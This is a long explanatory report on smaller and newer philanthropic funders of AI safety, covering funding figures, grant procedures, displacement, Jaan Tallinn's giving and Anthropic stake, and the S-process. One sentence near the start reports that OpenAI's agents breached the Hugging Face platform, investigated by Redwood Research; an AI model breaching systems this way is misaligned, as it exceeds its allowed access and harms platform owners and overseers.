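# Smaller and newer philanthropic funders of AI safety

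## Who pays for AI safety work and how a grant is made

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act in ways their developers cannot control. Many donors care most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Their money pays for technical research on testing and controlling AI models, policy work on rules for AI companies, training for newcomers to the field, and infrastructure such as public datasets, conferences and shared offices. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, gives examples of its grants in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It supported Percy Liang at Stanford University in creating Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking skills that evaluators now run on leading models before release. It paid think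 tanks, including RAND, to study how computer chips could enforce limits on AI. It also supports BlueDot Impact, whose online courses have trained over 4,500 people.

Companies and governments also pay for some of this work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reported more than $5 million for 11 grantees in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a pooled research fund of over £27 million, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders. The case for charitable funding is partly economic. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, argue that firms have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety, since a company bears the cost of its own caution while most of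 the benefit goes to other people. Donors can also pay for scrutiny of the companies, which would carry less weight if the companies paid for it themselves. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory that runs on a grant from Coefficient Giving, investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

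### The funders by size

The table shows Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026. They cover only giving to AI safety, even for funders that also support other causes.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for one couple's foundation | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
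| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that gives and invests | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Europe and Asia | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds, mainly with Jaan Tallinn's money | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45M |
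| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | Public platform for grants | $6M | $8M |
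| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M |

Manifund warns that many of these numbers are best guesses from public information, and that some money appears in two rows, such as when Coefficient Giving pays BlueDot Impact or AISTOF makes grants through Manifund. It does not expect the double counting to change the overall picture much. The forecasts are the least reliable figures. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring material that it has since taken down, while the summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) forecast about $350 million by doubling Longview's apparent giving in the first half of the year. AISTOF publishes no yearly figures, so both of its entries are estimates. The $1.2 million in the last row is what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in 2025, down from $5–6 million a year through 2024. Its managers stepped back and closed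 it in August 2026, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF*, and most of the $4 million for 2026 is its remaining balance.

Even with a wide margin of error, the growth is large. The 2025 column adds up to about $570 million, roughly 70% of it from Coefficient Giving. The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, with a little over half from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2024. If climate giving has stayed near that level, it would be five to eight times AI safety giving in 2026. Most of the new money for AI safety comes from long-standing donors. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarked that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet attracted many new donors.

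Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It mainly directs Good Ventures' money, but its *2025 Letter from the CEO* also reports over $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes. It has funded AI safety, one of about a dozen causes, since 2015. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI grantmaking puts commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says they are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. (Manifund's figure for 2025, $409 million, is higher because it adds up the public grant lists of two whole funds.) The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment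 research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. According to the same post, staff time is the main limit on further growth.

### The steps of a grant

Funders either look for projects themselves or take applications. Coefficient Giving more often finds projects itself. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes an investigator who spots a promising person or organisation, has a first conversation and writes a short note for senior colleagues. According to Manifund, Macroscopic also looks for most of its grantees itself and leaves most proposals unanswered. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Six of the thirteen funders in the table take general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, the GTR fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, under a tenth of the total in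 that column of the table, so an applicant without contacts can apply directly for only a small part of the money.

Calls for proposals on a set theme are open to somewhat more applicants. Coefficient Giving has standing calls for training programmes and events. In Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), Astralis and Macroscopic offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. They asked for an application that takes less than an hour and promised a final decision within eight weeks.

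The funder then evaluates the application, which can take months. Coefficient Giving says a typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while complex or multi-year grants usually need four to six months. The investigator asks what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter and what might go wrong, then makes a written case to a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within one or two weeks. Staff must disclose conflicts of interest. Depending on how serious the conflict is, Coefficient Giving tells the other approvers, brings in an independent reviewer or takes the investigator off the case.

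Funders differ in how many people evaluate or approve a grant. On Manifund, one person with a budget can approve a grant, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time evaluators in 2026. Coefficient Giving now involves fewer people in the decision than it used to. According to its September 2026 post, a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

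Applicants wait from days to months for a decision. BlueDot Impact takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000, according to Manifund, and the GTR fund aims to give a first answer within 21 days. The Transformative AI Fund estimates six to eight weeks and warns of delays, while Coefficient Giving allows up to three months for its calls on training and events. *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, the launch post of a public funding platform, cites the slowness of big funders as a reason for starting something new. Large funders can also move quickly. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety, though its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has a Fields Medal, which few applicants have.

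The funder must also decide how much to give. Coefficient Giving asks applicants how they would use grants of different sizes, which shows what the extra money in a larger grant would buy. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* caps overheads at 10% of direct costs for universities and typically 15% for other organisations. Some funders have a policy of keeping grants within a narrow range. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely more than $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Macroscopic's grants vary more widely, from $100,000 to $15 million.

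Legal checks follow, and another institution often becomes involved at this stage. Coefficient Giving, for example, usually recommends that a body holding the money pay the grant, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a donor-advised fund at one of two large American charities. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity into which a donor irrevocably gives money or shares, and from which the donor later recommends grants. The check on an American charity may only involve looking it up in the tax authority's database. A foreign nonprofit commonly waits 45 to 90 days, because the funder must either establish that it is equivalent to an American charity or take formal responsibility for how it spends the money. Its key staff must also clear a sanctions check. According to Coefficient Giving, the median time from approval to payment in 2024 was 22 days for American nonprofits and for individuals,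 40 for foreign nonprofits and 76 for foreign universities. Over 99.5% of the grants it had conditionally approved eventually went through.

Many projects start as one person or a small team without a charity of their own. They can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money on their behalf. Manifund helped with fiscal sponsorship and payments for the first $1 million round of grantmaking.ai, according to *Find funding fast*. Coefficient Giving can also pay an organisation without charitable status if it legally exists and has a bank account in its own name, but its checks on such organisations tend to take longer.

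Contact is often light after payment. Coefficient Giving requires no written reports by default and commonly checks in every six months by phone or with a form. Grantees must return unspent money from a restricted grant unless they get an extension. As a renewable grant nears its end, Coefficient Giving investigates again what the grantee has achieved and whether the case for funding still holds. If it does not, the grantee may get an exit grant. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, a guide for a different cause, says that an exit grant is often one more year of funding at the same annual level, but is not guaranteed.

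Funders differ in how much of their grantmaking they make public. Manifund publishes proposals, donors and amounts. Coefficient Giving by default describes its grants on its website after paying them, but Manifund found that several large AI grants were missing from the database, including the one to Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but had published no list of recipients by November.

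### Marginal value, counterfactual impact and displacement

Grantmakers judge what a grant adds partly by marginal value, the good done by the next dollar given to an organisation. This usually falls as the organisation receives more. Suppose a laboratory asks for $300,000. The first $100,000 would keep its lead researcher, which a funder values at 10 points; the second would hire an assistant, worth 6; and the third would buy extra computing, worth 2. If another group could do 4 points of good with its first $100,000, a funder with $300,000 should give the laboratory $200,000 and the other group $100,000. That yields 20 points, compared with 18 if the laboratory gets everything.

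The same logic holds for whole fields. When Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promised $3.5 billion more for global health, Reid wrote in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) that more funding naturally lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants. In an appeal for new donors, Coefficient Giving estimates that it can typically point outside donors to AI safety projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants.

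Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone else would have paid the lead researcher. The expected impact of the funder's first $100,000 is then 8 points instead of 10. But in that case the grant also frees the other funder to spend its money elsewhere. If that money would do 5 points of good, the full estimate adds 20% of 5, or 1 point, for a total of 9. GiveWell makes similar adjustments for its health grants and acknowledges that they are very uncertain.

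Displacement, which grantmakers call "funging", occurs when one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same organisation. Suppose a large funder wants the laboratory to have $200,000 and will cover any shortfall. A small donor gives $50,000, so the large funder cuts its grant to $150,000. The laboratory still receives $200,000, and the small donor has in effect given $50,000 to whatever the large funder supports next.

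Displacement also encourages donors to keep their plans secret. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, two donors, Alice and Bob, are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Whoever learns of the other's plan first can give nothing and spend the money elsewhere, so both have a reason to keep quiet and wait. GiveWell's preferred solution is for them to be honest and pay half each. A large donor can do something similar by committing to a fixed share of the gap, so that a small donor's dollar adds a full dollar that year. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) notes that if the unfilled part of the gap carries over, an extra gift today still reduces next year's gap, and therefore the amount the large donor gives next year.

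### Why dependence on one donor worries grantees

The most obvious risk of relying on one large funder is that a grantee may not survive if the money stops. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and few others could replace it, since one year of that is over half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give to all its grantees in 2026. Some groups cannot get Coefficient Giving's money or do not want it. Coefficient Giving says that certain conservative policy groups may not suit Good Ventures, and 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* noted in 2024 that many think tanks outside the United States do not want to appear under the influence of an American organisation. A dominant funder's mistakes also affect the wider field. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see the rising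 returns to technical safety research, and it is glad that AISTOF was already funding some. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their income from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept about one more from Good Ventures. Even with more donors, several could lose money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of both Moskovitz and Tallinn depend heavily on AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies would hit several of the field's main funders at once. One commenter on his draft thought that this might be tolerable, because safety funding may be worth less if AI has stalled.

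## Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn: early donors who also backed AI companies

Before Coefficient Giving took up AI safety in 2015, the field depended on small donations and a few people who had made fortunes in technology. Peter Thiel and Elon Musk had made money from the payments company PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn had helped build Skype, the internet calling service. All three donated to research on the dangers of advanced AI and also put money into companies trying to build it.

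### Thiel and the Singularity Institute

Thiel's gifts went mainly to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had co-founded in 2000. Yudkowsky at first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI quickly, but he became convinced that it could destroy humanity, and the institute changed its purpose accordingly. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. In 2006 Thiel offered $100,000 to match other people's gifts, and MIRI publicly lists his foundation's contributions as roughly $1.6 million in all. That is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving recently granted to Resolution, but few other people who could give that much took the subject seriously at the time.

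Thiel also backed the institute's Singularity Summits, conferences where investors and technologists met people who worried about AI. Tallinn gave a talk at one around 2010, as his interviewer recalled in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*. The founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory that set out to build general AI, used the 2010 summit to reach Thiel, and his venture firm became one of their first investors. Musk and Tallinn also invested.

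Thiel's sympathy for the field did not last. In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, which leaked to the press, he described the Antichrist of this century as someone who wants to stop science, and gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples.

### Musk's research competition and his money for OpenAI

In January 2015 Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. The institute spent most of the money through an open research competition. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them. Coefficient Giving contributed about $1.2 million of that.

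The average award was a little under $200,000. The largest, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many others went to university computer scientists to study questions such as how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, or how it could explain its decisions. A few projects dealt with economics, law or autonomous weapons, and MIRI also won a grant. A second round in 2018 gave about $2 million to ten more projects. Thiel had supported one institute outside academia, whereas Musk's gift let university researchers apply for safety money much as they would for any other research grant.

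In December 2015, Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges from backers including Musk and Thiel. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk had urged them to announce that figure and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI says he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. He left the board in 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the following year.

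Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. At the trial in May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, according to Forbes' *Fortunes Of Anthropic's Seven Cofounders More Than Double To $16.6 Billion Each*. That is roughly 200 times the total given by all its donors, by OpenAI's figures. After leaving OpenAI, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, but he founded a competing AI company, xAI, the same year.

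### Tallinn's path from Skype to AI risk

Kahn (2020) judged in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more than any other technology investor, including Musk, to address the threat from AI. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who grew up under Soviet rule and ran a games company in the 1990s. He co-founded Kazaa, a service for sharing files directly between users' computers, and later used similar technology to help build Skype. His fortune came from the sale of Skype in 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023).

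In April 2026 Tallinn described on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast how he became interested in AI safety. In 2007 or 2008, while looking for something to do after Skype, he found Yudkowsky's essays. The roughly one thousand essays were out of order and full of cryptic links, so he wrote software that sorted them by date and told him which links to follow. He eventually concluded that Yudkowsky could write faster than Tallinn could read, and emailed him. They met in March 2009 and, according to Semafor, talked for four hours at a restaurant in San Francisco airport. Kahn says instead that Tallinn's investment in DeepMind first sparked his concern. Tallinn's account is more likely to be right, because he met Yudkowsky a year before DeepMind existed.

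At first Tallinn supported the few small groups already working on AI safety and tried to make the work respectable, especially in universities. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute two years later. He also gave to MIRI and to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Most of his grants, though, have gone to the United States. He told a reader who asked why that he found his collaborators around San Francisco because, when he began, almost everyone who knew anything about AI safety lived there, apart from some people in Oxford.

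### His yearly giving and his published commitments

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn publicly committed to give, in each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. He told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. The formula protected him from having to give more than he could afford after a crash, but it also meant that a fall in the price would reduce the minimum he had promised grantees.

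In 2021 ether's lowest price was $718.11, so Tallinn's commitment was $14.4 million. He made $22 million in what he calls endpoint grants, which exclude money that a recipient will pass on to others. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* notes that this total may be slightly too high, because $1.9 million went to organisations that make grants themselves. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100 and the commitment was $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in endpoint grants, plus $2 million for administration and for software that helps donors. The commitment almost tripled in three years only because ether had become more expensive, and he exceeded it in both years.

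The pledge ran through 2024, and he has kept giving since without a similar formula. For 2025 he promised at least $10 million to the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists amounts totaling about $34 million, more than three times that minimum.

Tallinn said that the fund's public list left out about half of his philanthropy, in an exchange on the online forum LessWrong under the title *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. That is hard to reconcile with the figures for 2024, when the list showed about $41 million, or four fifths of the total he reported. The missing share may have been larger in other years, or he may have been counting money that his yearly totals leave out.

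### What he wants his money to achieve

Tallinn publishes a list of priorities for his giving, and much of it concerns limits on AI. He favours certification of data centres, speed limits for AI, laws that make developers liable for harm, and rules requiring companies to label AI as such. He also wants committees with the power to veto dangerous projects, and off-switches that work worldwide. The list includes constructive projects too, such as AI tools that strengthen human thinking, medical technology, safety specifications for AI, and controls built into computer hardware.

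A critic in the LessWrong exchange thought these restrictions would put little pressure on companies. The critic had liked the liability proposal but thought industry lobbying had since made such laws harder to pass. The critic also thought labels would inform the public without stopping anyone, and a veto committee would probably fail as other supposedly independent boards had, because companies could influence, restructure or ignore it. The critic found the remaining ideas too complicated and suggested instead funding local coalitions that oppose new data centres and already have the support of residents and environmental groups. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and he passed the criticism on to the people drafting one.

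He has since changed his strategy. For some years he and the Future of Life Institute tried to persuade lawmakers to regulate AI like other industries, but he told Hsu that this had made little progress with the current American administration. He now wants to create popular demand for rules, so that politicians find it easier to act. He thinks the main obstacle is that people in Western countries say AI is bad when asked about it, but don't mention it when asked an open question about what is bad. He sees public demonstrations of what AI can do as one good way to change this, since AI companies give them little priority.

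Tallinn also opposes campaigns that stress job losses or other familiar harms in the hope of reducing existential risk as a side effect. He argues that campaigners should say what actually worries them, while admitting that the other problems matter too. His own giving has sometimes addressed both kinds of concern. In 2018 and 2020 he gave cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty, a London AI company, for work on problems such as biased algorithms and data privacy. He told Kahn that methods which make today's systems easier to understand might also make a more intelligent system safer to use.

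### His stakes in DeepMind and Anthropic

According to Semafor, Tallinn had invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups by 2023. He was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and sat on its board. Sources disagree on whether he funded OpenAI. Kahn calls him an early backer. Semafor reports that he offered to pay for its safety research and met its staff regularly, but in the end put no money in. Semafor's account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and based on an interview with him.

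Dario Amodei left OpenAI, where he had led much of the research, to start Anthropic with several colleagues. According to Semafor, Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard the news, but Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a profile of Tallinn, says Amodei approached him in early 2021. Tallinn led the first funding round, which raised $124 million that year. None of these accounts makes clear how much of it was his own money. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Anthropic* also lists Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now called Macroscopic) as investors. Tallinn and these three investors are all backers of today's safety funders, and all owned part of Anthropic from the start.

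Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. He told Hsu that a conflict of interest would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who worked at Coefficient Giving, because he wanted someone on the board who shared his worries. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024.

### Did his investment speed up the race?

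Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the beginning. He welcomed a company that focused on safety, but told Semafor that "this is proliferation." One more competitor could push all the others to move faster.

His main defence is that Anthropic would have existed anyway. In the LessWrong exchange he argued that well-known AI founders can easily raise money and that venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic if he had declined. He thought the founders might even have got a better price for their shares, but did not want investors who cared mainly about profit to shape their early strategy. His critic accepted that venture capitalists would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars. Anthropic's later fundraising is weak evidence about what would have happened in 2021, because later investors were buying into a company that already had staff and models. Google had put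 in $300 million by early 2023, and the company raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026.

Even if other investors would have supplied the money, the approval of people known for their concern about AI may have been harder to replace. Tallinn conceded that such "aligned" investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he was not sure. This is more plausible given his argument to Hsu, in another context, that AI companies hire talented people more easily when their leaders admit the danger, because many researchers take it seriously themselves. He argued that a leader who dismisses it has to pay more for staff. If he is right, a reputation for safety helps a company compete, and early support from safety donors adds to that reputation.

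The computer scientist Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He wanted to avoid signalling approval of its plans, taking part in something he thought raised existential risk, and becoming biased in the company's favour. Tallinn admitted that the worry about signalling approval had made him hesitate too, and that he had discussed it with Yudkowsky at the time. He still did not think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest.

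The two also discussed whether investors should think in terms of a policy rather than a single decision. Each investor can say that the company will find money elsewhere, but if all of them reason this way, together they fund it. Tallinn called this a fair criticism and linked it to functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Dai did not want to rely on that theory. He suspected that people's motives and beliefs differ too much for one person's refusal to invest to be strong evidence of what others will do.

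Tallinn has since said that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had hoped to build a comfortable lead and then slow down to make AI safe. According to Tallinn, that plan stopped working once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared. Musk helped to found OpenAI and xAI, and Tallinn led the first investment in Anthropic, though the race might have taken place without their money.

### How much influence did he gain?

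Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy had been to "displace money that doesn't care". An investor who worries about AI takes the place of an indifferent one and can speak to the founders. By April 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed." Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. Anthropic said it never signs petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious laboratory he had seen, and praised it for holding back its chatbot Claude while it worked on safety. But he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems, and wanted governments to cap the computing power companies use to train them.

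His influence has shrunk further since then. He told Hsu that each stakeholder had less of a voice as Anthropic's board grew, and that events moved too fast for him to follow from outside San Francisco. In spring 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its most capable model, Mythos. Tallinn called this the first serious counterexample to his view that AI companies will not regulate themselves, but said he had played no direct part in the delay. He does not believe he can make any of the companies do something against its will.

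This outcome fits his own argument about funding. If the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere, they had little reason to give him lasting control in return. He may have influenced them in private conversations that neither side has described, but there is little public evidence that his investments gave him a say in how the laboratories behave.

### The conflict of interest

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict regulation of AI, which could reduce the value of Tallinn's shares. He still backed the 2023 call for a pause and the institute's 2025 statement against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without broad public support. The limits proposed in both would apply to Anthropic.

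A conflict of interest can also have less visible effects. Tallinn named financial interest as the most obvious reason people dismiss the danger of AI, and quoted the writer Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to explain something to a person whose job depends on not understanding it. Tallinn's high opinion of Anthropic may well be correct, but he is not a neutral judge of the company. A grantee may also hesitate to criticise Anthropic if much of its income comes from a shareholder, however that shareholder would actually react.

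The critic on LessWrong suggested, as a partial remedy, that investors publish any concerns about a company before investing. Engineers could then consider those concerns when deciding whether to work there, and the public could hold the managers to account over them. Tallinn did not say whether he would do this. He replied that outside AI he could hardly remember worrying that a startup might do more harm than good, which in his view also explains why so many technology investors dismiss the risk.

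Tallinn's gifts to Faculty were a much smaller but more direct conflict of interest, because they added to the assets of a business in which his investment company owned just under 9%. The gifts paid for safety research and, according to Faculty's chief executive, helped it hire several specialists.

### Turning AI shares into grants

Tallinn's strongest argument is financial. He describes his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He can give more when he is richer, and he expects his gifts to be needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should be worth the most.

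Suppose a donor considers fast and slow AI progress equally likely, and believes that a dollar for safety does three times as much good if progress is fast. With $100 million in cash, the expected good is 0.5 × 100 × 3 + 0.5 × 100 × 1 = 200 units. AI shares with the same average value might be worth $180 million if progress is fast and $20 million if it is slow. The expected good from the shares is then 0.5 × 180 × 3 + 0.5 × 20 × 1 = 280 units.

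The calculation assumes that the donor can sell in time, but shares in a private company are hard to sell. If the donor can sell in time in only half of the fast cases, the total falls to 145 units, well below the total for cash. In this example, shares are better than cash only if the donor can sell them in time in at least 70% of the fast cases. Tallinn acknowledged on LessWrong that illiquidity is a big constraint on his giving and that his policy does not work well if powerful AI arrives very soon. He also told Hsu that powerful AI is probably years away rather than decades.

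Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 loosened that constraint. The company raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, and the price closed the first day at $97.17 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). Founders and staff gained, as did investors including Amazon and Google (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*).

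The size of Tallinn's share is uncertain. The title of the Forbes.kz profile, published ten days after the listing, translates as "How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire". That gives little indication of the size of his stake, because one estimate had already put his wealth at $900 million in 2019. In April, Hsu suggested a figure of about $10 billion to Tallinn, who did not confirm it. The figure came from an AI model, and Hsu warned that it could be totally wrong. Even a small stake would be large compared with Tallinn's past giving. At the $965 billion valuation that Forbes reported in May, 0.1% of Anthropic was worth almost $1 billion, about 19 times his grants in 2024.

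Turning shares into grants takes time after a listing. Early investors often agree not to sell for some months, and a large holder who sells quickly can push down the price. Tallinn must also find good uses for the money. When a reader asked in 2025 whether he had a plan for giving it all away before advanced AI arrives, he said no. He wrote that his forecasts were too uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.

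## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the S-process

Tallinn makes most of his public grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For each round, he and the organisers recruit a temporary group of evaluators, called recommenders, to help choose the grantees. The recommenders, who often disagree, state how much they would value each additional dollar to each applicant, and software turns those values into a list of grants. The fund calls this the S-process, short for "simulation process", because Tallinn can see how the list would change if he trusted one recommender more and another less.

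One round in late 2019 distributed $2 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, while the 2025 round came to $34.9 million. The twelve rounds over that period total about $146 million, including $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a similar programme with its own recommenders. Most of the money goes to work on AI, but the grants range widely. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who helped design the fund's software, mentions a grant for advocacy to give rivers legal rights.

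### From application to grant

Applicants fill in one form, which the fund accepts all year. Charities in most countries, some companies, and any project with a fiscal sponsor can apply, so a researcher working alone must find a sponsor first.

The form also serves as a request for a Speculation Grant, a quick grant that one trusted person, called a Speculator, can approve. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses the Speculators. In early 2025 there were about 40 of them with a combined budget of around $20 million, up from $4 million when the program started, according to the fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. A typical budget is $400,000, according to the grant directory Granted AI. Recommenders later evaluate the same projects, and the fund adds more to a Speculator's budget if they judge that Speculator's grants to have been better.

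The Survival and Flourishing Fund also uses Speculation Grants to decide which applications enter a round, guaranteeing a place only to applicants who receive one within two weeks of the deadline. Recommenders can add other applications themselves but rarely do, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. Most applications that no Speculator backed never reached the recommenders, so this figure is not the share of all applicants who received money.

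If the amount later recommended in the round exceeds the Speculation Grant, the fund pays the difference. If it is lower, the grantee keeps the full Speculation Grant. In 2025 the Secure AI Project kept its $520,000 Speculation Grant although its recommendation was only $383,000. Seven grantees kept such surpluses, totaling $590,000.

The recommenders first declare conflicts of interest. They skim all the applications, study some closely and draw a curve for each one they evaluate. The curve shows the marginal value of money to that applicant, and it can fall or stay level but never rise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has taken part four times, reported after his first round in 2021 that he set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent in between. Recommenders then meet several times, vote on which applicants to discuss,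 read each other's notes and revise their curves until the last meeting.

Tallinn draws curves too, but his show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. They determine how much of his money each recommender controls. The software then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time moving a small sum ($1,000 in 2021) from that recommender's budget to the applicant they value most at that point.

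Tallinn can adjust the amounts at the end and make grants that the S-process did not recommend. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the round had finished. The S-process recommended $223,000. Tallinn knew Tegmark, a fellow founder of the Future of Life Institute, far better than most recommenders did, but their relationship also made an independent check more useful.

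Finally, the fund publishes the list of grantees with the amount each group of recommenders contributed. Recommenders may publish their own curves and notes, as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the anonymity of colleagues who want it.

### A worked example

Suppose two organisations, X and Y, have applied, and Tallinn's curves give recommender A $150,000 and recommender B $100,000 to allocate. Both recommenders draw straight lines, so the value they assign to each extra dollar falls at a constant rate until it reaches zero.

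| Recommender | Value of X's first dollar | X's curve reaches zero at | Value of Y's first dollar | Y's curve reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $200,000 | 5 | $100,000 |
| B | 2 | $100,000 | 8 | $160,000 |

If A and B decided separately, A would give X $125,000 and Y $25,000. A would then value the next dollar to either organisation at 3.75, so A would have no reason to shift money between them. B would give everything to Y, because B values even the last dollar to Y at 3, but the first dollar to X at only 2. X and Y would each receive $125,000 in total.

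The result is different if they take turns and count each other's gifts. A gives to X and B gives to Y, $1,000 at a time. After 100 turns each, both organisations have $100,000 and B has nothing left. A values the next dollar to X at 5 and the next dollar to Y at zero, because B has already given Y as much as A thinks Y can use. A therefore gives the remaining $50,000 to X, so X finishes with $150,000 and Y with $100,000.

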